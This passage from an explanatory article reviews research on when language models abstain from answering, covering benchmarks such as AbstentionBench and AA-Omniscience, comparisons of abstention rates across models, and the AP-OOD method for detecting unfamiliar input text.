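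Pan and colleagues object that TruthRL fixes the abstention threshold at 0.5 for every question. But their adjustment changes sign at exactly 0.5, so it strengthens the existing push on either side without moving the threshold. This may be why the gains were small. With one eight-billion-parameter model, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 score than TruthRL on 17 of 31 test sets, and each method had only one training run.

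The starting model mattered much more than the training method. On questions with a false premise, the five methods Pan and colleagues compared had F1 scores of 56% to 58% with Llama-3.1-8B and 70% to 80% with Qwen3-8B.

### How often language models abstain

Unlike a classifier, a language model can abstain by asking for the information it lacks. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram. The right response is to ask for the dog's weight. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing details, false premises or answers that nobody knows. They created some by deleting necessary information from mathematics and science problems.

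Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that size made almost no difference to abstention, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training models to reason step by step made them abstain 24% less often on average, including on mathematics and science questions. Some of these models gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues could increase abstention with carefully written instructions, but they doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness.

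Pan and colleagues tested newer models on parts of the benchmark. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Reason for abstaining | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100.0% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| Unclear intent | 100.0% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Answer may be out of date | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |
| Missing details | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
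| False premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Subjective question | 85.7% | 92.9% | 100.0% |

Missing details and false premises remained difficult for all three. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 14 to 56 questions per row, so small differences mean little. The low figures for outdated answers may also be misleading. The benchmark counts a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the tested models' training data ended, but a newer model may have learned the new answer.

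A high abstention rate does not show that a model recognises when it should abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer and one with a false option in its place, and both let the model abstain.

When the correct answer was available, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing that answer raised the rate by only five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. Astra had one of the largest increases, from 63% to about 74%, but nearly half of its abstentions were on questions with a correct option.

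Wilcox and colleagues count those abstentions as errors, which is too strict when the model cannot answer the question. Many of the questions concern a result from a single paper. A model that was not trained on that result cannot determine whether the right option is missing, so it should abstain on both versions. Astra also had the highest accuracy on the questions it answered.

Models have clearly improved on benchmarks that penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one made of difficult factual questions. A model gains points for right answers, loses points for wrong ones and loses none for abstaining, on a scale from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 48,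 even though the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy.

The models differ greatly in how they reach such scores. Of the questions it did not get right, Gemini 4 Argon answered only 4% wrongly, and abstained or answered partially on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a score of 46. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable answered 22% of all questions wrongly, which is about two thirds of those it did not get right. A hospital might prefer a model like Gemini, while someone who can check the answers might prefer one like Fable.

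Users cannot always set this balance through the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with prompts that stated how confident they had to be before answering. The models abstained more often when given an added instruction about abstaining, but their behaviour hardly changed with the stated threshold. Abstentions were also difficult to count, and for one model, two ways of classifying the same replies gave abstention rates of 20% and 1%. An engineer who needs a particular error rate should therefore set the threshold outside the model, as COIN does.

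Real requests may also be unanswerable for reasons that benchmarks leave out. *EARS* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating AI agents, points out that a request may fail only because of a particular system's limits. For example, an agent without access to a hospital's records cannot look up a patient's last scan, however clear the question is.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

A system can also check whether a text is unfamiliar before generating anything. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to summarise BBC articles. When given CNN articles, it sometimes responded with "All images are copyrighted". A summariser has no fixed classes, so it has no class probabilities to make uniform. AP-OOD instead trains a separate detector on the model's internal features and leaves the model unchanged.

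The model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. Earlier detectors averaged these lists over the whole text, which can hide what is unusual about it. For example, if every familiar text has two tokens, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has two at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), they all average to (0, 0).

AP-OOD uses an average that gives more weight to tokens pointing in a learned direction. With the direction (1, 1), the familiar tokens have similarities of 2 and −2. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average similarity is 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens have a similarity of 0, so their average is 0. The detector squares the difference between each text's average and the typical average for familiar texts, which gives 0 for the familiar text and 3.7 for the unfamiliar one. The full method adds up these squared differences over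 many learned directions.

AP-OOD can learn from familiar texts alone or use outliers as well. With outliers, it becomes a binary classifier that treats $e^{-d^2}$ as the probability that a text is familiar, where $d^2$ is the total squared distance. An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 has a 0.90 probability of being familiar and a loss of 2.4, so training pushes it further away.

Hofmann and colleagues used up to 10,000 web texts as outliers for the summariser. Detection improved as they added more, and AP-OOD had a higher AUROC than the three competing methods at every number they tried. Its largest reported gains came without outliers. In that setting, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts, the best earlier method accepted an average of 27.8% of unfamiliar texts, while AP-OOD accepted 4.7%. The improvement was smaller for a translation model, from 77.1% to 70.4%.

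They warn that the choice of outliers shapes the boundary the detector learns, and that their tests cover only a small part of the unfamiliar texts a system could receive. The problem is harder for large general-purpose language models because it is unclear which texts should count as unfamiliar. Their training data are often secret and cover an enormous range of subjects over several stages of training.
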